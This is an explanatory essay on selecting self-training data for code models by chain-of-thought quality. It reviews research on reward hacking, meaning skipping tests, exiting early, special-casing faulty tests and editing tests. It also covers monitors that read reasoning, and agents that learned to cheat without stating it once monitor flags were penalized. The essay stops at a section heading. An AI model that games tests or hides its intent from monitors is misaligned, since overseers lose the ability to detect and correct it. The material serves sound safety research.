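# Selecting Self-Training Data on Reasoning Quality, or Leaving the Chain of Thought Unselected

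## How models are trained on their own successful runs, and why overseers read their reasoning

Self-training improves a language model using text that the model wrote itself. A developer has the model attempt each of a set of tasks several times, then trains it further on the successful attempts. Programming suits this method because a computer can check a program by running it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes self-improvement as most powerful where checking is that easy.

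Many current code models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their thinking before they act or answer. This written thinking is called the chain of thought (CoT), and one run consists of the CoT, the actions and the final code. Tests check the code, but nothing checks the CoT unless the developer adds another rule, such as requiring a second model to approve the reasoning before the run enters the training set. The people who oversee these models also read the CoT to find out what the models are doing, and they might learn less from it if training favors reasoning that looks good.

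### One round of self-training

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a complete round of self-training. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and trained it lightly on 300 solved exercises from APPS, a collection of programming problems. It then solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first attempt. Next, they sampled eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems and ran every program against the problem's unit tests, which check that a program does what it should. For 527 of the problems, at least one program passed every test. The researchers trained the model further on 1,300 passing programs, after which it solved 25.5% of the held-out problems.

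That loop uses a rule called the test gate, which keeps a run if its code passes the tests, regardless of its reasoning.

A developer can then repeat the round, using the improved model to generate the next batch of attempts. Zhou and colleagues did this three times with a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote small video games, keeping the games that launched without an error. For kinds of game the model had never trained on, the share that launched without an error rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. The number of usable games also grew, from 67 in the first round to 186 in the third.

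The strictness of the gate matters a great deal. When the researchers replaced the launch check with a laxer one that let through 887 of 888 candidates, the first round's gain vanished. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs did no measurable harm, provided enough remained to fill the training set, while letting in a quarter of the wrong ones lowered performance by about 1.6 percentage points. So discarding good runs, within limits, is safer for a developer than keeping bad ones. A further filter is appealing because the test gate can't catch bad programs that pass the tests by a trick.

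### From STaR to current practice

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the loop for written reasoning in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each question. They then fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. On a test of commonsense questions, the resulting model scored within half a point of a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. The researchers state their assumption that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. Nobody had to check the reasoning itself, which they considered an advantage.

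When the model failed a question, STaR gave it the right answer as a hint, had it write a justification, and then deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had reached the answer unaided. Some of the reasoning in the training set was therefore written backward from a known answer, so it could read well without being what produced that answer.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. In their well-known version of the method, they selected attempts on more than the final answer. They sampled 100 attempts at each school mathematics problem, dropped those with wrong answers or wrong intermediate calculations, and kept only one attempt for each distinct list of equations. Accuracy for the smallest model, LLaMA-7B, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

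By 2026 the procedure is routine. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files and running commands. *FailForge* (2026) reports that most training pipelines for code agents keep the verified runs and discard the failures. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a stage of rejection sampling and fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. Developers also apply the same filter to another model's runs. For *Marathoner* (2026), they trained a much smaller model on 40,820 Kimi K3 runs that had passed every unit test. Strictly, this is distillation and not self-training, but it raises the same question of what to do with the reasoning.

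The evidence is mixed on whether a model's own runs need filtering before it trains on them. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on its own unfiltered runs cut its average benchmark score from 0.405 to 0.205, while fine-tuning on filtered runs raised it to 0.421. Yet *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports substantial gains from fine-tuning a model on its own unverified programs, given the right sampling settings. The results may differ because the first paper used long agent runs and the second used single solutions. For the long runs that code agents produce, it seems safer to assume that some filter on the outcome is needed.

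### Why even a test gate teaches reasoning

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the text in the training set. In STaR that text includes the rationale: writing *x* for the question, *r* for the reasoning and *y* for the answer, the method pushes up log *p*(*r*, *y* | *x*) for every example whose answer is right, and ignores the rest. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) defines the STaR loss over the same pair. By the ordinary rules of probability the quantity splits in two:

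log *p*(*r*, *y* | *x*) = log *p*(*r* | *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

The rightmost term trains the model to produce the answer, given the reasoning. The term before it trains the model to produce the reasoning itself, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a run has 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of code, ten of every eleven tokens the model learns to reproduce are reasoning.

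In one training example that DeepSeek-AI prints, the task is to write a small Python class that stores words and their definitions. The code takes about ten lines, and the reasoning before it is several times as long. It includes concerns about capital letters and empty strings, and a check of the expected output done without running the code. A test of the code doesn't evaluate this reasoning, but fine-tuning on the run trains the model to produce it.

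Developers leave some text out of the loss. The recipe in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), for example, masks the prompts and the feedback from executed code, since the model did not write them, and trains on the agent's actions and final programs. Deleting the reasoning and training on the code alone is risky. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on answers without reasoning and found that the models could quickly stop producing complete reasoning. In some settings, the models still answered well when they did reason. Masking the places where reasoning was missing, so that the models were not trained on its absence, prevented much of the decline in complete reasoning.

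### What "reasoning quality" can mean

A reasoning-quality filter fits between the test gate and the fine-tuning step. The runs that passed go to a judge, which may be another model, a trained classifier or a simple heuristic such as a check for repeated sentences, and only those whose chain of thought wins approval go on to training. Published recipes already contain such filters. What they look for varies, and at least five different things go by the name of quality:

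- Readability. A person can follow the text. This says nothing about whether the reasoning is right.
- Logical validity. Each step follows from the steps before it. The check on calculations by Yuan and colleagues is a narrow case.
- Agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The code does what the reasoning concluded it should do.
- Absence of guesswork. The model worked the answer out and did not hit on it by luck. Since a judge cannot observe luck, developers use substitutes; *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, favors questions on which several sampled attempts agree.
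- Absence of stated bad intent. The text contains no plan to cheat, deceive or do harm.

A run can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a model writes that the tests try only three inputs, so it will return the three expected outputs without computing anything, and then does so. The reasoning is readable, valid if the aim is to pass the tests, and consistent with the code, and the model isn't guessing. Only a filter for bad intent would remove this run. Now suppose the model pursues two wrong theories about a bug, changes a line more or less at random and finds that the tests pass. That run fails on validity and guesswork, although its reasoning is entirely candid.

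Open guesswork can count against a response when selecting training data but in its favor when grading reasoning for an overseer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes, among other filters, one that removes responses that clearly indicate guesswork without adequate reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) give full marks for completeness to a chain of thought that openly shows the model picked a multiple-choice answer at random, because nothing is hidden. Anyone arguing for or against filtering on "quality" needs to specify which quality they mean, and evidence about a filter for readability does not carry over to a filter for intent.

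### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the kind of case that leads overseers to read a model's reasoning. During the training of a reasoning model, OpenAI gave it partly finished code repositories and told it to make all the unit tests pass. In one run, the model wrote that it could skip all the tests by defining a setup function that always skips, and then added that function to the repository's test configuration. This is reward hacking, passing the tests or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. It is a verbalized hack because the model stated what it was doing in its chain of thought. The same edit would have been a silent hack if the model had not mentioned its purpose. A test gate that checked only for failed tests would have kept the run either way.

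OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, read the runs and flag such attempts. A model or person in this role is called a monitor. The monitor caught far more hacks when it saw the chain of thought along with the actions than when it saw the actions alone. A reviewer can easily spot a two-line function that skips tests, but not a bug planted somewhere in ten thousand new lines. If the chain of thought states the intent to plant that bug, reading it could save the reviewer most of the work.

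*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) offers two reasons why a model would write down something that gives it away. The first is necessity. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, has a fixed number of layers, and a long enough series of dependent steps cannot fit inside them, so the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. The second is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they could manage without it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of today's successful monitoring depends on each. Skipping the tests hardly takes a long series of steps, so propensity was probably the main reason the model gave itself away in OpenAI's example. That should worry anyone who plans to fine-tune on selected reasoning, because propensities are the kind of thing fine-tuning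 changes.

### Monitorability, readability and faithfulness

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. The property might be whether the model hacked its reward, or something harmless, such as whether it used a hint. A better monitor raises monitorability, and so does a model whose text reveals more. Researchers can measure it without looking inside the model. They choose tasks where they can independently establish whether the model cheated, show the monitor the chain of thought, and count how often the monitor is right.

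Readability depends only on the text. Emmons and colleagues call it legibility and score it by whether a person could follow the reasoning, so even a confused chain of thought scores high if a person can follow the confusion. They also score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. All five models they tested scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage on hard problems that the models had solved. A readability filter would probably remove few runs from models like these, at least on similar problems.

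A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues point out that no one can measure faithfulness directly, because no one can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mention one indirect test, which is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it seldom does, the text may be performative, meaning that it looks like the reasoning behind the answer but did little to produce it.

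A chain of thought can have one of these properties and lack another. If a model writes fluent paragraphs about the structure of a repository and then disables a test without mentioning it, the reasoning is readable but useless to a monitor that sees nothing else. A muddled note that omits most of what the model computed but includes the words "skip the tests" is far from complete, but it is enough for the monitor to catch the problem. Overseers mainly need monitorability. A judge that grades prose mostly measures readability, so higher scores are weak evidence that the reasoning gives a monitor more information.

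### The choice

A developer with a set of passing runs has to decide whether to also select them on their chains of thought. Suppose the set contains some hacks that the tests missed. Keeping every run trains the model to hack, and to say so when the hacks are stated in the reasoning. Discarding every run with stated bad intent leaves fewer hacks, but all the remaining ones are silent. There is reason to fear that this filter would teach the model to hack silently, because OpenAI found that a model penalized for such statements kept cheating without making them. One position is to select on reasoning anyway, because bad reasoning is bad training data and a run should meet some standard of thought as well as pass the tests. The opposing position is to let the tests alone decide, regardless of the reasoning's content or style. A middle position is to select only for informativeness, so that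 a developer may discard a run if a reader can learn too little from its reasoning about what the model did, but never because the reasoning reveals something bad.

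## The case for selecting runs on the quality of their reasoning

Fine-tuning on a run teaches the model the reasoning as well as the code, but tests check only the code. Suppose a model plans to pass the tests by any means, finds that the ordinary solution passes, and submits it. The code is a legitimate solution, so the run would pass even a perfect test, and training on it makes the same reasoning more likely. On a later problem where the ordinary solution fails a test, that reasoning may lead to a hack. A developer who wants to prevent this has to select runs on the reasons given in the chain of thought.

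The case is stronger for hard problems, because tricks can make up a larger share of the runs that pass the tests. In a hypothetical example, if a model solves a set of problems honestly in 60% of its attempts and passes by a trick in another 3%, one in 21 of the runs the developer keeps is a trick. If the model solves a harder set honestly in only 6% of attempts and tricks still work 3% of the time, a third of the kept runs are tricks. Developers have good reason to train on problems that a model only sometimes solves, but a pass on those problems is the weakest evidence of an honest solution.

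The argument holds only if bad reasoning does damage even when it led to good code, it is common enough among passing runs to matter, and a filter can find it.

### Honest code and suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, looked for damage of this kind. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with the test cases printed in the prompt, one of which was wrong. A correct solution would fail that test. To pass them all, the model had to special-case its solution by writing code that recognizes the faulty test's input and returns the wrong output the test expects. A test gate would therefore have kept the hacks and discarded the correct solutions. The researchers instead had a language model judge whether each run was a hack and checked its verdicts by hand, which made their outcome filter better than most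 developers could hope for.

They generated the runs under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, because otherwise it would get no reward. Under this prompt, 28% of the runs were hacks. The researchers sampled ten runs for each problem and picked one at random from those the judge had not flagged as hacks. They then searched for hacks the judge had missed, and removed the two or three they found. The final training set had 146 runs, all honest as far as anyone could tell.

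The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on this set in two ways. When they left the hack-encouraging prompt in the training examples, the model hacked less on new problems of the same kind, as expected after training on honest runs. When they replaced the prompt with an innocuous one, a step they call re-contextualization, the model hacked significantly more than it had before fine-tuning, and nearly as much as a model trained in the standard way only on hacks.

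The reasoning in the 146 runs suggests an explanation. Half of the chains of thought mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identify one of the tests as wrong. In one run, the task was to return the smallest of three integers, and a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and wrote that it could add a condition to work around the incorrect expectations if required. It then decided to implement the correct logic first, and its whole solution was a call to Python's built-in minimum function. The code is unobjectionable, but fine-tuning on the run without the original prompt trains the model to bring up workarounds when nobody has asked for them.

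Most of the set looked nothing like this. When a reader asked for random examples, the researchers drew ten runs and rated two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent. Strikingly, such a diluted signal outweighed 146 honest final answers. One commenter suggested that it is easier to change how a model reasons than how it answers. If the fine-tuning mostly made the model focus more on tests in its reasoning, and the model then kept its answers consistent with that reasoning, it would hack more often.

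The results on other models are mixed. Azarbal and colleagues trained three larger or newer OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's runs, again without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more afterward, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which already hacked at high rates, hacked less. When hacking already comes up in a model's reasoning, 146 examples of deciding against it may help more than the suspicious thoughts hurt. Still, every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

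That last comparison helps to rule out subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through text with no visible connection to the trait, as the main explanation. The researchers reasoned that a largely subliminal effect would not carry over to a different base model, and this one did. They allow that subliminal transfer may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

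### Whether the reasoning was to blame

The experiment needed an unusual mismatch between prompts. The researchers generated runs with a prompt that encouraged hacking, then trained on them as if the model had reasoned that way without it. A developer who samples and trains under the same prompt is closer to the condition in which hacking fell. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. But a similar mismatch could plausibly occur in practice. As a commenter pointed out, developers already use prompt self-distillation, in which they generate runs with a carefully built prompt and then train without it, so that the model learns to perform as well on its own. If that prompt pushes the model to make the tests pass, the developer has roughly repeated the experiment.

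Another objection is that the outcome filter may have skewed the data. Some problems offer little reason to special-case, so a run whose reasoning mentions special-casing but whose code is honest is more likely to come from one of those. Removing the hacks could then leave a set in which talk of hacking is unusually common for the problems it contains. The researchers replied that they had kept one of the ten runs for each problem, so many problems with high hack rates still contributed an honest run. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a problem on which all ten runs were hacks contributed nothing. Another reader made the related point that training contained no hacking responses while the evaluation didn't exclude them, so the two differed even though their problems came from the same source.

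A more serious gap is that the researchers never trained on the code without the reasoning. If hacking had risen just as much after training on the 146 solutions alone, the reasoning would not have been the cause. Several commenters asked for this test, and one guessed that most of the increase would disappear. The researchers agreed that it would be very informative, as would a version with rewritten reasoning. The suspicious passages make the reasoning the most likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

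The discussion also exposed an ambiguity in the claim that training reinforces the "why". Fine-tuning makes a line of reasoning more likely, but it may not strengthen the process inside the model that first produced it. One commenter said that the gradient adjusts the model in whatever way most easily makes those words more likely, which could strengthen a different process. Filtering on the chain of thought changes which reasoning the model learns to write, but whether it also changes the model's reasons depends on how closely they are connected to what it writes.

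One commenter proposed the most direct experiment on the case for filtering, which would keep the perfect outcome labels and also drop the runs whose reasoning states an intention to pass the tests. The commenter gave an 80% chance that this would at least halve the effect on the other base models. The researchers replied that they could select reasoning that doesn't mention tests from the ten samples for each problem. They predicted that if this halved the mentions, the effect would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the others. The exchange ended without results, so the best-known experiment in favor of filtering offers only predictions as support.

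Dropping every run that mentions the tests may also be unwise. A careful programmer who notices a wrong test should say so, and a fifth of the runs did. A filter on test mentions would remove these runs along with the scheming ones. A narrower filter on stated intent would keep them, but it could favor runs that hack without saying so if the outcome labels were imperfect. If stated intentions matter, it could also be useful to train against a monitor that detects them, which safety researchers call the forbidden technique. The researchers were uneasy about this implication of their results.

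### How often correct answers come with invalid reasoning

Measuring the share of passing runs with bad reasoning requires a reliable way to check reasoning, and there isn't one for ordinary prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. The generator records which quantities each problem contains and how each depends on the others, so a program can check a solution line by line.

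In their running example, a problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. The solution first finds the number of one organ per manatee (18), the number of manatees in the marsh (three more, so 21) and the number of a second organ per manatee (also 21). It then adds the two organ counts and multiplies the sum by the number of manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Thus 21 + 18 gives 16, and 16 × 21 gives 14. The problem also includes a sentence about walruses in an estuary as a distraction.

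The checker confirms that the solution uses only quantities it has already defined, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last line defines the quantity in the question. It also compares each line with the generator's record to see whether the line uses the right inputs. The number of manatees and the number of the second organ are both 21, so a solution could use the wrong one in the sum and still reach 14. The checker would mark that solution invalid, and some of the invalid reasoning the researchers counted is of this kind.

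They trained a small model with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, each paired with a valid solution that contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than any in training.

| Operations in the problem | Answers correct | Correct answers with invalid reasoning | Share of that invalid reasoning that looks sound until compared with the problem |
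|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% (20 of 4,047) | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% (256 of 3,410) | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% (750 of 2,376) | 51.2% |

A developer who ran one round of self-training on the hardest problems and kept every correct answer would get a training set in which nearly a third of the reasoning was invalid. The model had never seen an invalid solution and had no incentive to produce one, and doubling the length of training did not help. The last column shows that a judge looking for muddled reasoning, undefined terms or bad arithmetic would miss about half of the invalid reasoning at 23 operations and nearly all of it at 15. To catch the rest, the judge would have to work through the problem itself.

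The 31.6% figure should not be carried over to code. An iGSM answer is one of only 23 numbers, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. A decent set of unit tests is much harder to pass by luck. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against extrapolating directly from small models and synthetic problems to frontier systems. The trend plausibly does carry over, since the invented figures at the start of this section also show flawed runs making up more of what passes as honest success becomes rarer.

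The same study also tested whether training on flawed reasoning does harm, and its results are evidence against strict filtering. The researchers trained more models on deliberately damaged solutions. In one version, they scrambled the words and symbols in roughly the first tenth of each solution's sentences into a meaningless block. The resulting model wrote no valid solutions, yet it answered 83.9% of the 20-operation problems correctly, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on clean solutions. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy on these problems fell to 43.5%, still well above the 18.0% of a model trained to answer without reasoning. The scrambled block contained the right names and numbers in the wrong order, and the model could apparently make some use of them.

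Models trained on solutions with reasoning from a different problem, however, solved 16.5% of the 20-operation problems, slightly worse than with no reasoning. On problems within the training range, they solved 81.7%, compared with 87.6% for the model without reasoning.

*CoT-Proxy* (2026) reports a similar contrast for code agents. Small models learned from another model's agent runs, with a summary of the reasoning at each turn. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the summaries so that each turn had a well-written summary of some other step. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, training with shuffled summaries beat training on the actions alone by only 5 points. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software repositories, it did worse than training on the actions alone. Models trained on matched summaries did much better on both benchmarks. One of these models also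 relied heavily on reasoning while doing the tasks, as its success rate on SWE-bench fell from 21.7% to 5.1% when the researchers switched its thinking off.

Neither study filtered a pool of correct runs, but together they suggest that reasoning has to concern the task to be worth training on, and that it can contain a fair amount of error before the model's accuracy suffers. This supports filtering out irrelevant reasoning more than it supports requiring every step to be valid.

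### Training on filtered and unfiltered correct runs

In a fair test of filtering, the researcher trains two copies of the model on correct runs from the same pool, one on a random selection and the other on runs whose reasoning also passed a check. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, made this comparison for code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

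For mathematics, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem identification number, and they set a similar trap for code. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The model increasingly used the leaked answer while writing what looked like a normal solution. To tell hacks from honest solutions, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. If the model's response was still correct, it had not depended on the leak. The logic puzzles contained no leak, but they were multiple-choice, so the model could be right by guessing.

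The researchers stopped the reinforcement learning before reward hacking became dominant, sampled responses to the whole training set and kept the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on a subset of these, chosen at random or by one of two filters. One filter, TRACE, cuts a chain of thought short at several points and forces an answer at each, on the theory that a model using a shortcut can give the answer early. The other, GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint), is the researchers' own method.

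GRIFT does not grade the prose. For each run, it computes a gradient, which here means the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that chain of thought more likely. The full gradient is far too large to handle, so the method takes it only for small add-on parameters in five of the model's layers. It chooses the layers that change the model's internal representation of the text the most. A random projection then compresses the result to 1,024 numbers, the run's fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model reads the 16 runs nearest the center of each to decide which group contains more hacks. With *d*ₕ for a run's squared distance from the center of the hacking group and *d*ₙ for its squared distance from the center of the other, the run's hacking score is

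exp(−*d*ₕ) / (exp(−*d*ₕ) + exp(−*d*ₙ))

The score rises as the run gets closer to the hacking group. The hypothesis is that a model computes differently when it exploits a leak than when it solves the problem, and that this difference changes the gradient even if the text reads the same.

| Training data for the final step | Code | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 19.6% | 30.5% | 45.6% |
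| Correct runs, selected at random | 15.9% | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Correct runs, selected with TRACE | 15.4% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| Correct runs, selected with GRIFT | 23.3% | 37.1% | 53.5% |

For code and mathematics, these percentages count only answers that did not depend on the leak. The code column is the best evidence for the position. Training on runs selected only for correctness made the model worse at the real task than before training, while training on correct runs that GRIFT also selected made it better. The model also relied less on the leak after GRIFT. On prompts that contained the leak, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 54.6% after random selection.

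These gains are real but modest, and the tests were small. The 7.4-point gain on code is about 20 of 271 problems, and the 5.2-point gain on logic puzzles is about 12 of 230. The code experiment also started from a pool with many hacks, because the researchers had planted the leak and let the model learn to use it. A developer with a cleaner pool would probably gain less. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning on problems without the leak, it reached 36.5% on code, so the filter recovered only about a third of the gap between random selection and that figure. If a developer can find and close the loophole, doing so looks like the better first step.

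The results offer much less support for the filter that most people have in mind, a model that reads the reasoning and grades it. GRIFT detected hacks on code with an F1 score of around 80%, a measure that combines how many hacks a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. Qwen2.5-32B, which read the responses and looked for hacking, scored about 10%. These were mostly silent hacks, and the researchers describe Qwen2.5-32B as a representative text-based method, not the best one possible. But GPT-5.3, a much stronger reader, also had trouble. It judged between 94% and 100% of the code runs at the center of the more honest group to be honest, while by the test with the wrong answer, only 55% to 59% of that group were.

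The fine-tuning comparison didn't test how choosing runs with such a reader would affect the final model. The detection scores give little reason to expect it to help much against silent hacks. It might do better against guesswork on logic puzzles, where the flaw can be visible in the argument. For those puzzles, the researchers had GPT-5 decide which responses were sound, using eight criteria that included correct use of the rules, consistency and coverage of every necessary case. They treated its verdicts as the truth but considered it too expensive to use as the text-based detector, since it would have to judge every chain of thought. GRIFT also takes a lot of computing, at a reported average of 2.8 minutes per run, or about 47,000 hours for a million runs.

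### Filters in published training recipes

Developers already select training data on the quality of its reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes it as common for reasoning models to start with chains of thought that developers have heavily filtered and polished. DeepSeek-AI used reasoning from an earlier model, R1-Zero, for the cold start of DeepSeek-R1, the first fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. That reasoning often switched languages and was hard to read, and according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators filtered and then corrected it. Correction goes further than selection because the model then learns from sentences that people rewrote.

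DeepSeek-AI filtered again at the later stage of rejection sampling. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the company kept about 600,000 reasoning samples, all with correct responses. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the model's output was sometimes chaotic and difficult to read. The final set, which included other kinds of task, had about 800,000 samples, of which 211,129 were for code.

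According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen team applied a longer list of rules to Qwen3's cold-start data, where every problem came with a verified answer or code tests. The team removed responses with wrong answers and responses that looked too similar to items in the validation set. The other four rules concern how the response reads. They exclude the guesswork mentioned earlier, substantial repetition, inconsistency between the thinking and the summary, and inappropriate changes of language or style.

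The practice continued in 2026 with *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a model for robots. Its developers drew four attempts at each question from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, filtered them on three criteria, and kept about a million examples of reasoning. They then discarded that model and trained a fresh copy from the pretrained checkpoint on these examples, so the new model's reasoning habits came largely from what passed the filter. The procedure would work the same way for code.

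These recipes show that selecting on reasoning is ordinary and practical at scale. They aren't evidence that it makes models more honest, and most of the rules weren't designed for that. The DeepSeek rules would have kept the run about the smallest of three integers, because its reasoning was short, in plain English and free of code blocks. Qwen's rule on inconsistency comes closer to the concern about reasons. In another run from the perfect-labels experiment, the model wrote that the function needed to handle special cases explicitly to pass the tests, said it would write the function that way, and then wrote an honest solution. A judge enforcing consistency might well have removed that run, but it would have had no grounds to remove it if the model had carried out its plan.

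## The case for leaving the reasoning unselected

Opponents of reasoning-quality filters would keep the run in which the model planned for special cases but wrote honest code, because the reasoning reveals something the code doesn't. They argue that a model trained only on results gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If training also depends on how the reasoning looks, the model can satisfy the judge either by reasoning well or by writing text that passes for good reasoning while it does something else. An overseer will struggle to tell which has happened, because the reasoning is what they would have used to check.

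### Why training on results leaves room for candor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind OpenAI's summary of its monitoring work, explains why a model would write down a plan to cheat in the first place. Reinforcement learning on results searches for chains of thought that make a highly rewarded answer more likely. Since the model learned its language from human text, the most useful reasoning is probably text that people can follow. Suppose an agent can either pass the unit tests by a trick or write a general solution. If it first writes that the task seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, the trick becomes the more natural continuation:

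*p*(hack | CoT) > *p*(genuine fix | CoT)

A reward for passing the tests then reinforces the statement along with the trick. A test gate has much the same effect.

Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in this kind of training to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Training shapes both only through their effect on the result, so either can contain things developers train the model not to show in its output, such as an intent to misbehave. The step-by-step text that an ordinary chat model writes on request is less trustworthy, because developers train it, like the rest of the model's output, to look helpful and harmless.

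A model with no incentive to hide its reasoning may still leave things out. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports obfuscated reasoning even after training against monitors that saw only the output. But the case for leaving the reasoning unselected requires only the weaker claim that judging the reasoning adds to the problem. For example, three runs might pass the tests: an honest solution, a verbalized hack and a silent hack. If the developer rewards only passing, all three earn the same reward. If the developer also requires that no monitor object to the reasoning, only the verbalized hack loses its reward. Training then moves the model toward whichever of the other two is easier to reach. That may be the honest solution when the task is within the model's ability, but when the model can't solve the task, a silent hack may be the only way left to earn the reward.

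### What the monitor caught

Baker and colleagues measured how much an overseer stands to lose. They monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model as it trained on coding tasks with unit tests. The model found two hacks that worked on almost any task. One exploited a bug that let it exit early without running all the tests, and the other raised an exception that caused the tests to be skipped. Reinforcement learning quickly spread both hacks to nearly every task. Each left a recognizable string in the code, so the researchers could later find the cases with a text search and count how many the monitors had flagged.

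| Monitor | What it read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Share of flags that the text search confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and CoT | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and CoT | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Reading the chain of thought cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The last column understates the monitors' accuracy because it counts a flag on any other kind of hack as a false alarm. The largest gain was on the early exits, perhaps because a line that ends a program looks ordinary in a patch. In one of those runs, the model wrote that the full implementation would be hard, that exiting might satisfy the tests, and that doing so was unnatural. Detection also depends on which model reads the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini missed most of the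 hacks even when it could read the reasoning, but it often failed to give any verdict, so the long instructions may have confused it.

The researchers used the flags to repair the training tasks. After they fixed the bugs behind the two hacks, the rate of each fell sharply. The monitor had flagged the second hack before the human team noticed it. It also flagged tricks that worked on only one task, such as recovering a reference solution that someone had left in the environment by mistake. A test gate would have kept those runs, and the developer would not have known to improve it.

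The 95% figure applies to two crude hacks that were easy to count. Baker and colleagues found few hacks that the monitor had missed, but they describe this as anecdotal and had not yet searched systematically.

### Putting the monitor's verdict into the reward

Since the monitor worked so well, the researchers tried using it to train the cheating away. They gave a less advanced model small codebases in which some unit tests failed, and told it not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test with the model's edits in place but failed at least one once they restored the original tests. This measure misses other exploits, such as hardcoding the expected answers. After reading the runs, the researchers judged that editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

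The baseline agent earned its reward by passing the tests. Its cheating rose steadily during training, and it wrote about the cheating openly. By the halfway point, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. The other agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the same monitor raised no flag.

With the penalty, the second agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline throughout training, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a fairly high rate, and the share of cheating runs the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In one example OpenAI published, the agent's reasoning reads like ordinary debugging, with several theories about where a counter goes wrong, but the agent then removes the failing check from the test. Without the separate measure of cheating, a developer would have seen an agent that passed its tests and gave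 no cause for alarm.

Baker and colleagues withheld the actions from the monitor to isolate the effect on the reasoning. This made such simple hacks possible, but anyone who compared the reasoning with the edited test would have noticed the problem. They acknowledge that complex hacks may be harder to carry out without reasoning about them in readable text, but they expect that difficulty to shrink as models become more capable.

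### Light and heavy pressure

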